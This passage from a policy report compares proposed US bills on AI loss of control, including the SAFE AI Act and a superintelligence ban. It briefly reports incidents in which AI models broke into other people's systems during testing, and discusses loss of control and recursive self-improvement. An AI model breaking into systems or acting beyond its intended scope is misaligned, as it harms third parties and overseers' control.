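| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

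The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining the security experts' approach with Coxon's. Its liability rule would cover a case like Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with the company running the test. Its evaluators would not need an invitation, and its limits on capability growth would amount to a pacing agreement that the labs could not simply leave. The MONITOR Act would have done less about this year's incidents, because the models broke into other people's systems during testing, and one of the models chiefly responsible was never meant for release.

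An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, explicitly addresses loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it would have the Department of Energy evaluate such risks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) groups the bill with California's law and the EU's code of practice as rules that address the problem. The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than California's law does, including any system that operates beyond its intended scope or contrary to instructions. That definition would probably cover all the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it might also cover a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief.

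The nearest equivalent to Coxon's ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. (SecureWorld reported on 10 September that they had introduced it the week before, while Fortune described Sanders as still promising it.) Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who advised on the bill, applies the objection about irreversible accidents to legislation, arguing that lawmakers should regulate recursive self-improvement itself rather than wait for its results.

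The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if the new Congress passed it in its first week, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. In Coxon's more aggressive scenarios, things are out of control by the end of 2027.
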